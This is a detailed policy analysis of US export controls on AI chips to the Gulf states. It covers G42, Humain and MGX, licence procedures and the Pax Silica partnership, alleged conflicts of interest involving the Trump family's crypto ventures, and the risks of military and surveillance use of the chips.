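The argument is much weaker for total computing power. A company can make up for slower chips by using more of them. This takes more electricity and networking, but China has plenty of electricity. With 900,000 H200s, Chinese companies could train models far beyond those they could train on a few hundred rented GB300s. The rental threshold would be easier to defend if BIS published a limit on total sales to China and explained how the limit and the threshold are related.

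Saudi Arabia has promised $1 trillion in investment, accepted security conditions at Humain and become a Major Non-NATO Ally, but its largest publicly announced approval is for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Chinese companies have received approval for far more computing power in total, even though China is under a US arms embargo. Saudi negotiators can point out that the United States has already accepted a larger risk with China. American officials can answer that the chips for Riyadh are newer, and that the approvals for Chinese companies do not show that a data centre in Riyadh will keep its chips away from Chinese users.

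## How chip access ties the Gulf to American technology and capital

A Gulf data centre that runs on American chips also needs American software and replacement parts, and often American customers. Gulf funds, in turn, invest in US data centres and AI companies. G42 had to give up its Chinese suppliers and its shares in Chinese companies before it could get American chips.

### Chips, parts and software

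Nvidia is the Gulf's main supplier of AI chips, but Humain also buys from AMD. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X chips, connected by Cisco equipment, are already serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. A second supplier helps Humain if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but not if Washington decides to restrict chip exports, because BIS controls both companies' exports.

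Foreign companies make some of the parts in these servers. OpenAI ordered memory chips for Stargate UAE from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Factories in Taiwan make most of the processors. The foreign direct product rule still gives the United States legal control over many of the finished chips, though enforcing it is easier when allied governments cooperate.

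Software ties buyers to Nvidia more gradually. Developers write much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company that switched to Huawei's chips would have to adapt and retest its programs. CUDA runs on the buyer's machines and keeps working without Nvidia's help, but the buyer needs Nvidia for updates and security fixes.

Nvidia depends much less on the Gulf. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, the 35,000 chips approved for Humain would cost $1.75 billion, under 1% of the more than $200 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for its 2026 financial year. The 500,000 chips a year reportedly planned for the UAE would equal up to an eighth of that revenue.

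### Who runs the chips and who uses them

A data centre's owner may not run the chips inside it. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but the partners said in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If G42 receives a fifth of the UAE's chips, as Bloomberg's sources said, American companies would get about four-fifths.

Published approvals are too incomplete to confirm that split. By November 2025 Microsoft had chips or licences for the equivalent of 81,900 A100s in the UAE, or roughly 7,000 to 11,000 GB300s. G42 had approval for up to 35,000 GB300s. Other American companies may hold many more, but neither they nor BIS has published a full count.

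The operator's nationality matters in a dispute because US officials can give orders directly to Microsoft or Oracle, which have their headquarters and most of their assets in the United States. The Emirati authorities control the land and electricity that an American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi uses, as well as physical access to the building. Either government could therefore stop the data centre from working, but would find it hard to run it alone.

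Gulf companies also need American customers, because their home markets are too small to fill campuses of this size. The unnamed American customer in Humain's October expansion will use 50 of the 84 megawatts:

50 ÷ 84 × 27,000 ≈ 16,000 chips

If that customer left, Humain would have to find another user for about $800 million of hardware. Many Chinese companies would want it, but the November rule requires a licence for large rentals to them.

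American AI companies gain sites, electricity and capital in the Gulf, while new data centres at home can wait years for a grid connection. But they can also build in Europe, Asia or elsewhere in the United States, so they have more alternatives than the Gulf states do.

Compliance systems also tie Gulf companies to the United States. G42 designed its Regulated Technology Environment around American requirements, and Morgan Lewis expects the frameworks that Emirati companies have built to shape what Washington asks of others in the region. A Saudi or Qatari company that copied those frameworks would spend heavily on controls meant to satisfy American officials, and would lose much of the benefit if it later bought Chinese chips. American officials rely on the operators for most of their information about who uses the chips.

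### Gulf money in American AI

The UAE's promise of $1.4 trillion and Saudi Arabia's of $1 trillion cover many industries, so we can't tell from them how much has gone into AI. The largest AI deals are easier to trace. In January 2025 MGX became one of the four initial equity investors in Stargate, the OpenAI-led plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. That October, a group of investors including MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy the American operator Aligned Data Centers at a value of about $40 billion. MGX was to provide only part of the money.

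Other Gulf investors have bought shares in the companies that develop AI models. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. In February 2026 Humain announced a $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI, which is set to become one of its most important customers. Three months earlier, the two companies had said they would build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia.

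These investments give Gulf governments influence mainly before they sign a deal. An American company that needs several billion dollars quickly has reason to listen to a fund that can provide the money, and to argue in Washington for that fund's home country. Once the fund has bought a minority stake, it usually cannot direct the company, and a stake in a private company can be hard to sell. The US government can also freeze foreign assets in a serious dispute. A Gulf state could still withhold its next investment, and that option matters most while AI companies are raising money on this scale.

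### US screening of Emirati investments

The July 2026 rule may also affect how the United States screens some of this money. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Most filings are voluntary, but an investor must file at least 30 days before completing certain deals with US businesses that work with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

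One test for a mandatory CFIUS filing is based on export law. If a business makes or develops critical technology, which includes many export-controlled goods, and would need US permission to export it to the investor, the parties must generally file, even if they plan no export. CFIUS counts only three licence exceptions when it applies this test. One is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which the July rule opened to some recipients in the UAE.

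Suppose a Texas company makes controlled thermal cameras that qualify for STA, and four Emirati investors approach it:

- A ministry wants 10% and a seat on the board. BIS has approved government agencies for STA, so the ministry may no longer have to file.
- A state-owned investment company such as Mubadala wants the same stake. State-owned companies do not share the government's approval, so it must file.
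- G42 wants the same stake. It must file too, because BIS approved it for AI chips and not for STA.
- The ministry wants 30%. It would probably have to file because of a separate requirement for investors backed by foreign governments.

The last case depends on the wording of the CFIUS regulations. In eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the STA exemption applies only to the critical technology test in paragraph (c). Paragraph (b) separately requires a filing when a government-backed investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a US business. The regulations define this as at least 25% of the votes in the business, acquired by an investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49%.

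Even the ministry with 10% must meet two conditions. Every critical technology the company makes must qualify, and the ministry must meet any STA requirement that applies before an export, such as a signed statement, even though nothing will be shipped.

Morgan Lewis concludes that the new opportunity appears limited to the UAE government itself. That leaves it little practical value, because Abu Dhabi invests mostly through state-owned funds and companies. Skadden, in a memo carried by Conventus Law, expects companies added to the list of approved bodies to have fewer mandatory filings, but this exemption would apply to them only if BIS approved them for STA. Latham & Watkins adds that a second exception, for certain technology and software, could remove the filing requirement in some deals. That exception does not depend on the list, so a private Emirati investor might benefit, but only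 if the exception covered all of the target's critical technology. CFIUS can still review an investment within its jurisdiction even when no filing is required.

A planned fast track for trusted investors could affect far more money. The Treasury expects to introduce it in 2027 and vet frequent filers in advance (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Pillsbury notes that the presidential memorandum behind the fast track includes sovereign wealth funds and calls for investors to avoid partnering with US adversaries. If the Treasury applies that condition strictly, Gulf funds will face a choice like the one G42 made over chips.

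### What G42 gave up

G42 used to build its data centres with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm, 42XFund, held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that G42 began removing its Chinese hardware and selling its holdings in China in 2024. Microsoft invested in G42 that year and took a seat on its board.

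The financial cost to G42 was probably modest. It got cash for its ByteDance shares, and the 35,000 chips it could buy in November 2025 were worth many times that stake. Replacing working equipment must have cost more, though G42 has not published a figure. G42 also lost bargaining power, because once it had removed its Huawei equipment, it could no longer threaten to stay with Huawei to get better terms from American suppliers.

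American suspicion of G42 continued after the withdrawal. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported on a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China had then used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". According to Mattone, the Biden administration had considered putting the company on the Entity List. The assessment predates G42's break with China, so it is weak evidence of what the company does now. But it describes a transfer of know-how, which counting chips and checking their location would not prevent.

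G42's commitments also do not bind every investor in Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 MGX took a 15% stake in the new company that runs TikTok in the United States, and ByteDance kept a minority stake. The US government had approved the deal, so the example mostly shows that it objects to some Chinese connections more than others.

### Chinese technology still in the Gulf

In 2025, Huawei offered the UAE a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and approached Saudi customers about them too. It also offered remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system built with the newer 910C. According to a July 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), Huawei had completed no sales from these offers. Potential customers in the UAE, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest.

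Saudi Arabia was more open to buying these Ascend chips. One source said talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, were advanced, though there is no public evidence that the authority bought any. Buying them would also have been legally risky, because the Commerce Department had warned that using them without approval could bring US penalties.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C AI chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. The UAE's reported allowance of 500,000 American chips a year would equal 83% of that, and each American chip is considerably more powerful. Most of Huawei's production was meant for China, where demand exceeded a million chips in 2025. The United States has since approved some chip sales to Chinese buyers, which could leave Huawei with more to export.

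Chinese companies are much stronger in the rest of the Gulf's digital infrastructure. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up data centres, supplied telecoms networks and sold AI systems for public administration across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). The magazine calls the shift towards American partners fragile because this older infrastructure is still running.

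New agreements followed in Saudi Arabia in 2026:

- In June the digital services company NHC Innovation signed partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance in Shenzhen (TradeArabia's *NHC Innovation inks strategic deals with Chinese majors* (2026)).
- In September Huawei agreed to work with the Saudi telecoms tower company TAWAL on networks inside buildings, as Jin (2026), in *Huawei доверили организацию внутренних сетей в Саудовской Аравии*, reported.
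- Warner (2026), in *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia*, described Chinese AI, robotaxis and factories arriving in the kingdom.

None of these agreements is known to involve a large sale of Chinese AI chips. A Saudi official could use a phone connected through Huawei equipment to reach a model running on Nvidia chips at Humain. Encryption can protect the contents of the official's request, but the network operator may still see when the official connects and how much data passes.

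Chinese AI models are harder still to keep out, because developers can download many of them free and run them on American chips with no further involvement from a Chinese company. G42 had given up Chinese hardware and shareholdings, but in September 2025 it and the Abu Dhabi university released the first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

### The American AI Exports Program

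The United States wants to sell AI models and services to the Gulf along with chips. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a package includes chips and servers, AI models, security software, systems for preparing data, and cloud services.

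From April to June 2026, groups of companies could propose AI export packages. US officials will present the chosen packages to foreign buyers, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* adds that the chosen groups also get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit. In its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), the International Trade Administration reported 78 applications and promised to review each one.

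The program could shorten a Riyadh buyer's wait for chips and make them easier to finance, but it does not remove the licence requirement. It could also make the buyer more dependent, since a customer that gets its chips, models and security software from one group has more to replace if it leaves. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds that non-American companies appear unable to join the groups, which makes the program less attractive to foreign partners. Under those terms, G42 and Humain could buy a package but could not join a group that sells one.

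### What Pax Silica requires

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Qatar signed its founding declaration on 12 January 2026 (Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement*, 2026), and the UAE became the ninth signatory later that week (Gulf News' *Major move*).

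Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* creates few definite duties. Governments "intend" to strengthen security cooperation and, for AI technology, will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". They also support reducing "excessive dependencies" and protecting sensitive technology from undue foreign control. The text does not name China, require members to remove Chinese equipment, set a minimum investment, provide for penalties or promise anyone a chip licence.

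American officials have described a more demanding partnership. A US statement quoted by Asia Times said members were committing to a process for aligning their export controls and foreign investment screening. Semafor called the initiative a crucial part of the administration's strategy to push allies to stop working with rivals such as China. A Gulf government that signed a large AI contract with Huawei would probably not be violating the declaration, but it could expect complaints from Washington and perhaps slower approval of chip export licences.

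The UAE signed a joint statement on AI in June 2026, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the nearly three dozen signatories favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on which kinds of technology and infrastructure need protection, including ports, energy networks and communications systems, and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

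Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the November declaration as part of the administration's effort to blunt China's edge in technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the members of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration proposes working groups, so "blockade" is a strong word for it, but the accompanying American export controls do block some sales.

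Members get help buying American AI products, which the Atlantic Council describes as a "concierge" service. But Qatar has signed both declarations and its companies still need licences for AI chips, so membership is not enough for trusted-partner status. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the partnership had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by mid-2026. Bean considers it the best available forum of its kind but finds few tangible results so far. A proposed investment fund would include Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, making the UAE a financier as well as a customer.

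### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that trade can give one country a weapon against others, although it is often thought to make countries less likely to harm each other because both would lose. Many global networks depend on a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Newman called this "weaponised interdependence". SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, is a standard example. The United States used its records to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western sanctions.

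Advanced chips meet the theory's main conditions. Buyers have few alternatives, and US export law reaches most of the supply. The United States can also gather information through licence applications, customer reports and systems such as G42's. Pax Silica may add to this through its planned Pax Pass project, which The National (2026) reported is for partners that ship high-value AI products. Bean thinks the project's real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on chips.

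Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, presents it as a defence against this kind of pressure. When India joined in February 2026, he said the members "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Members may well become less exposed to China, but they could also become more dependent on American chips.

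Chips differ from payments in one important way. A bank that loses SWIFT has trouble with its next international transfer, while a data centre that can no longer buy chips still has the ones it installed. Suppose G42 had 35,000 GB300s, could buy no more, and lost 5% of them to faults each year. After three years it would have:

35,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 30,000 chips

It would still have 86% of its original computing power. The greater loss would be relative to competitors. BIS's limits for national validated users, which it based on a forecast of the largest AI clusters, rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. If leading companies grew that much over the same three years, G42's size relative to theirs would fall to about a ninth of what it had been:

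(30,000 ÷ 35,000) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.11

A ban on new chips would therefore hurt a company trying to train leading models much more than a hospital using an existing model. It would also hurt most early in a building programme. The full Abu Dhabi campus needs 1.6 to 2.5 million chips, so 35,000 would be at most about 2% of the total. The United States loses some of this leverage with every delivery, and the July rule lets approved bodies take deliveries with no published limit.

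Other parts of the relationship could end much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned it, then restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. A Gulf ministry that runs its email and records on an American cloud could lose access to them in the same way.

| What the United States stops | Effect in the first days | Effect after a year or more |
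|---|---|---|
| New chips | Little, except for projects awaiting delivery | Expansion stops and the operator falls behind competitors |
| Replacement parts | Little while spares last | Capacity shrinks slowly |
| Software updates | Little, because installed copies still run | Security weakens and new models may not run well |
| Cloud services run by American companies | Customers may lose access within hours | Customers move to other providers if they kept copies of their data |
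| American AI models reached over a network | Users lose access at once | Users switch to open models, perhaps Chinese ones |
| American customers for Gulf data centres | The operator loses income | Buildings stand partly empty |

A full cut-off would hurt the United States too. American companies own many of the chips it would strand, and Gulf governments could respond by taking over those companies' data centres or cancelling investments. Other buyers would have a reason to look for non-American suppliers. A threat of limited action, such as delaying the next licence or letting G42's approval lapse in April 2027, is more believable and would do the United States less harm if carried out.

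### Anchoring, hedging and independence

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that supplying chips keeps the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" as it builds larger data centres. G42 is the best evidence, since it changed its suppliers, sold investments and accepted American oversight to get access. The effect should last beyond the first sale, because staff learn American systems and customers build on American software. The argument is weaker for countries as a whole. Saudi Arabia has bought American AI chips while continuing to sign agreements with Huawei, and there is no public sign that Humain has lost a licence as a result.

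That record fits the view that Gulf states are hedging by keeping good relations with both powers so that neither can dictate terms. They have money, energy and sites to offer, but Huawei's small offers in 2025 gave them little extra leverage over AI chips. They can hedge more easily with telecoms networks, open models and ordinary cloud services, where Chinese products are plentiful. They may yield under pressure even there, since a Saudi state-backed AI fund has said it would divest from China if the United States asked, according to the Bloomberg report.

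These terms of chip access limit the technological independence that Gulf leaders often say their AI projects will bring. An Emirati company can own a data centre and keep its data in the country, yet still need American permission to sell a server to its neighbour or rent a large cluster to a Chinese bank. G42 may have to become an American company to keep its exemption.

No Gulf state can make advanced chips, and switching to Huawei would replace one foreign supplier with another, so full independence was never realistic. The Gulf states can still gain some independence by training their own engineers, keeping copies of important data outside any single cloud and running open models that no supplier can withdraw. American chips can help with all of this, and those already installed would keep running if relations with Washington worsened.

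## Who decides, who gains and which uses are allowed

The Secretary of Commerce decides which companies join the UAE's list of approved bodies, after consulting two other officials. The Defense, Energy and State Departments can object to an ordinary export licence and take their objection as far as the president, but they have no such power over the list. This matters because companies chaired by a senior Emirati royal have done business with President Trump's family, and because the list includes the UAE's armed forces.

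### Ordinary licence review

An executive order from 1995 sets out the steps for reviewing a licence application:

1. BIS checks the application and, within nine days, sends it to the other three departments.
2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, refusal or conditions. BIS treats silence as no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, a committee of officials discusses the case and its chair, who comes from Commerce, decides.
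4. A department that still objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which votes, and then to a board of cabinet members.
5. The last appeal is to the president.

The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant. Few cases go beyond the third step, but the right of appeal gives Commerce a reason to settle objections early.

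The process also leaves a record of each application's parties, quantity and intended use, and of the departments' recommendations. The Export Control Reform Act entitles the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant congressional committees to information BIS has obtained, as the Senate Banking Committee (2026) noted in a July statement.

BIS gets less information when exporters don't have to apply for a licence. It noted in July that exporters using the STA exception must still file shipment details in the government's Automated Export System. That system covers goods leaving the United States, so it would not record a server sent straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

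### The UAE procedure and the case for speed

The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser on the UAE's list, but does not need their agreement. In May 2025, Trump made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting national security adviser as well. When one person holds both jobs, the Secretary of Commerce has only one person to consult.

BIS can still ask the Defense and Energy Departments for advice. But the departments have no vote, deadline or right of appeal, so a Commerce Secretary who expects an objection can leave them out. Energy runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and its expertise would be most useful when a company wants STA approval, which covers goods controlled for nuclear reasons. Defense is better placed to judge allegations such as the claim that G42's technology helped China improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 denies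 this claim. FDD (2025) notes that the missiles reportedly outrange some American ones.

The Commerce Department also promotes American exports, which can conflict with controlling them. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. If Trump's explanation is right, Commerce delayed a security decision for diplomatic reasons, and no other department shared responsibility for that decision.

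However, there is a good case for a faster procedure. BIS took nearly five months to issue its first licences under the May 2025 agreement, and G42's chips arrived up to 170 days after their approval. Just Security attributes part of the delay to infighting within the administration. Even Senator Warren, who wants stricter controls, complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026) that BIS had reportedly stopped issuing licences on time.

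Waiting is also expensive. If G42's 35,000 chips cost $1.75 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, a 60-day delay costs about:

$1.75 billion × 60 ÷ 1,825 ≈ $58 million

This argument is strongest for routine shipments to a company officials already know. But a place on the list covers every later shipment, with no limit on quantity and, for most of the approved bodies, no expiry date. If approval took 90 days instead of 30, a company would face the extra two-month wait only once. BIS could also keep the 30-day limit and let the Defense and Energy departments object within that time.

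### How the July decision was made

BIS used neither procedure for the July rule, because the rule amended regulations. The government classed it as "not significant", which normally exempts a rule from the White House review in which other departments comment.

Politico reported that month that career staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House went ahead anyway. Warren cited the report in an August letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked whether Defense, Energy and State had studied the risks and whether any had objected. In a letter from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked Lutnick whether the three departments had signed off. BIS did not mention any department's view in its notice.

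Both letters contain errors. Warren wrote that G42 had gained access to "other sensitive U.S. technology" besides chips, but BIS did not approve G42 for STA. The House members linked Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to arms embargoes, but the group for arms embargoes is D:5. These mistakes do not affect the letters' questions about who took part in the decision.

A president can legally overrule career staff, who may give too little weight to diplomacy. But without a published analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House addressed the warnings or ignored them.

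### MGX, World Liberty Financial and the Trump family

Trump, his sons and the sons of Steve Witkoff, the US Middle East envoy, founded the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Abu Dhabi company Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million, which valued the whole business at just over $1 billion. FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026) says World Liberty reportedly had no product at the time.

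Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, backed Aryam. He also chairs G42 and MGX. The Wall Street Journal, which revealed the purchase in January 2026, reported that about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs.

MGX's own dealings with World Liberty involved a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. In March 2025, MGX announced a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues. The issuer takes a dollar for each token, invests the money in safe assets and keeps the interest until someone redeems the token.

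MGX therefore did not pay the Trump family $2 billion. If the reserves earned 4% a year, a reasonable assumption for short-term US government debt, they would produce:

$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million a year

World Liberty would have to cover its costs from this income and share it with any partners, and the income would stop if Binance redeemed the tokens. The deal also gave a new stablecoin a very large first customer. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said using USD1 was MGX's decision.

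Sixteen months after MGX's announcement, BIS promised in the July rule to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Warren called the rule a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). A June report by her staff listed at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investments.

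World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest (IBTimes UK, *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions*, 2026). One reply was that Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November, Trump said he knew little about the company and could not tell his sons to stop running it (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*, 2026).

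The trust is a weak answer because, although it keeps Trump out of daily management, he knows that it holds a stake in World Liberty and he profits from that stake. His ethics filing, released on 1 July 2026, showed about $594 million from World Liberty token sales and close to $197 million from a stablecoin venture linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, according to Unchained. Warren puts Trump's gain from the Emirati deal at $263 million. These figures and the $187 million cover different recipients or payments, so they can't be added together.

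| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty | Wall Street Journal report; Trump's filing shows that unnamed "Third Parties" own a stake |
| MGX paid for its Binance investment in USD1 | Public since May 2025; Binance's chief executive has discussed it |
| Trump earned money from World Liberty | His own ethics filing |
| BIS promised MGX favourable review | BIS's July notice |
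| Sheikh Tahnoon sought chips from US officials after the investment | Press reports that Warren cites |
| The payments influenced decisions on chips | Inference, mainly from the timing |

*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, says the rule contains no evidence that the dealings influenced it. Some of the history is also evidence against a simple exchange of money for chips. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years before the investment, BIS left G42 out of the first licences in October 2025, and the UAE's help in the war gave the administration another reason to reward it. MGX is also a large investor in American AI, so officials could have favoured it without considering World Liberty.

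BIS did not explain why it singled out MGX, and an official who wanted to please the president could have done so without being told to. A conflict of interest exists even if nobody acted on it. The usual remedy is for the person with the conflict to sell the asset or stay out of the decision, but Trump has kept his stake.

### Inquiries and a lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. Senate Democrats asked for hearings in June and July but could not call them because they were in the minority.

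On 22 October, J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in the stablecoin company Circle, sued Trump, World Liberty, its holding company and Steve Witkoff on Circle's behalf. Greenberg argues that the two Emirati deals broke the Constitution's ban on officeholders accepting payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. He is seeking damages, the profits from the deals, and disclosure of any other foreign cryptocurrency payments to Trump. World Liberty says it follows all US laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*).

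Greenberg faces difficult questions. Aryam signed its deal before Trump took office, so the dates of the payments may matter. To show that Circle suffered a loss, Greenberg may have to prove that MGX would otherwise have used Circle's stablecoin. Similar suits from Trump's first term ended in 2021 without a Supreme Court ruling on their merits because he had left office.

Congress may learn more than the court does, at least at first. Democrats won the House in November and have promised to investigate the Trump family's cryptocurrency deals (Gioino, 2026, *‘Lawyer up’*). On 18 November Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 letters telling recipients to keep documents, some of them about alleged conflicts involving the family. Such letters do not establish wrongdoing (Stevenson, 2026, *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats*). When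 the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Garcia's committee will be able to demand documents and sworn testimony.

The most useful records would be drafts of the July rule that show who added the sentence on MGX, and any written objections from staff.

### Military and surveillance uses

Some limits remain on how the UAE's armed forces and government agencies can use chips they receive without a licence. Under Part 744 of the EAR, a seller still needs a licence if it knows the chips will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them. The controls on restricted companies and on large rentals to Chinese firms also apply.

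None of these controls covers ordinary military or police work. The Emirati air force could use H100s to find targets in drone footage, and a security agency could use them to recognise faces in a crowd or search intercepted messages. Since 2020, BIS has considered human rights when reviewing most licence applications, but there is no application to review when an approved agency buys chips. STA approval can also allow exports of some goods controlled for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment.

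The administration wants the UAE's armed forces to become more capable. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that STA would help equip the UAE's defence establishment to support American interests in the Middle East. The Emirati armed forces have been interested in AI for some time. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* reports that an Emirati brigadier general tried to recruit former members of a Pentagon technology team after contacting a US Defense Department liaison office.

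The UAE's record on surveillance gives reason for caution. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of dissidents, journalists and rival governments in an operation called Project Raven. The Emirati minister Anwar Gargash acknowledged that year that the country had a cyber capability, but denied that it targeted Americans or friendly states. Three of the former officers agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges that included breaking export controls on defence services.

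Another case involved G42 more directly. In December 2019, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. The following month, the Associated Press reported that corporate records listed G42 as the app's only shareholder. One of ToTok's creators denied that it was a spying tool. These cases are several years old and did not depend on today's AI chips, but they show that Emirati agencies have been willing to monitor critics and have had the technical help to do it. AI makes the material they collect easier to search.

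The most serious allegations about foreign conflicts concern Sudan. In January 2024, UN experts described as credible reports that the UAE was sending weapons through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. A year later, the US government concluded that the RSF had committed genocide and sanctioned seven RSF-linked companies in the UAE. The UAE denies arming the group and says its flights carried humanitarian aid. The International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

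Sudan also bears on whether Washington can rely on Emirati assurances. In December 2024, the Biden administration told Congress that the UAE had promised not to arm the RSF. The following month, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs said official briefings showed the UAE was still arming the group. If they were right, a written promise about how a ministry will use its chips deserves little weight unless someone can check whether it is being kept.

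There is no public evidence that the UAE has used American AI chips in Sudan or against dissidents. The UAE would need a licence to send a server to Sudan, which is in Country Group D:5. But Emirati officers could analyse drone footage in Abu Dhabi and send only the results, which the chip controls would probably not cover. BIS could reduce this risk by approving civilian ministries and the armed forces separately, and by asking the security agencies to report how they use large clusters.

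### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed stricter chip controls, but none of the four main bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export controls to the use of chips over a network | The House passed it in January 2026; the Senate has not |
| Chip Security Act | Requires security mechanisms that help the Commerce Department track chips | Pending |
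| AI OVERWATCH Act | Lets Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China | A House committee approved a version in January 2026; pending |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority over China and other countries of concern | The Senate passed it within a defence bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out; a separate bill is pending |

Bills that have not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sponsors can also try to attach a bill to a larger one that Congress is likely to pass, as the GAIN AI Act's supporters did in 2025.

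Representative Michael Lawler's remote access bill matters less now that BIS has issued its November rule, but it would still give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling rentals. The Chip Security Act would probably have the largest direct effect on the Gulf, because location checks would no longer be voluntary for G42. The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns sales to China, so it would not give Congress a say over sales to the UAE.

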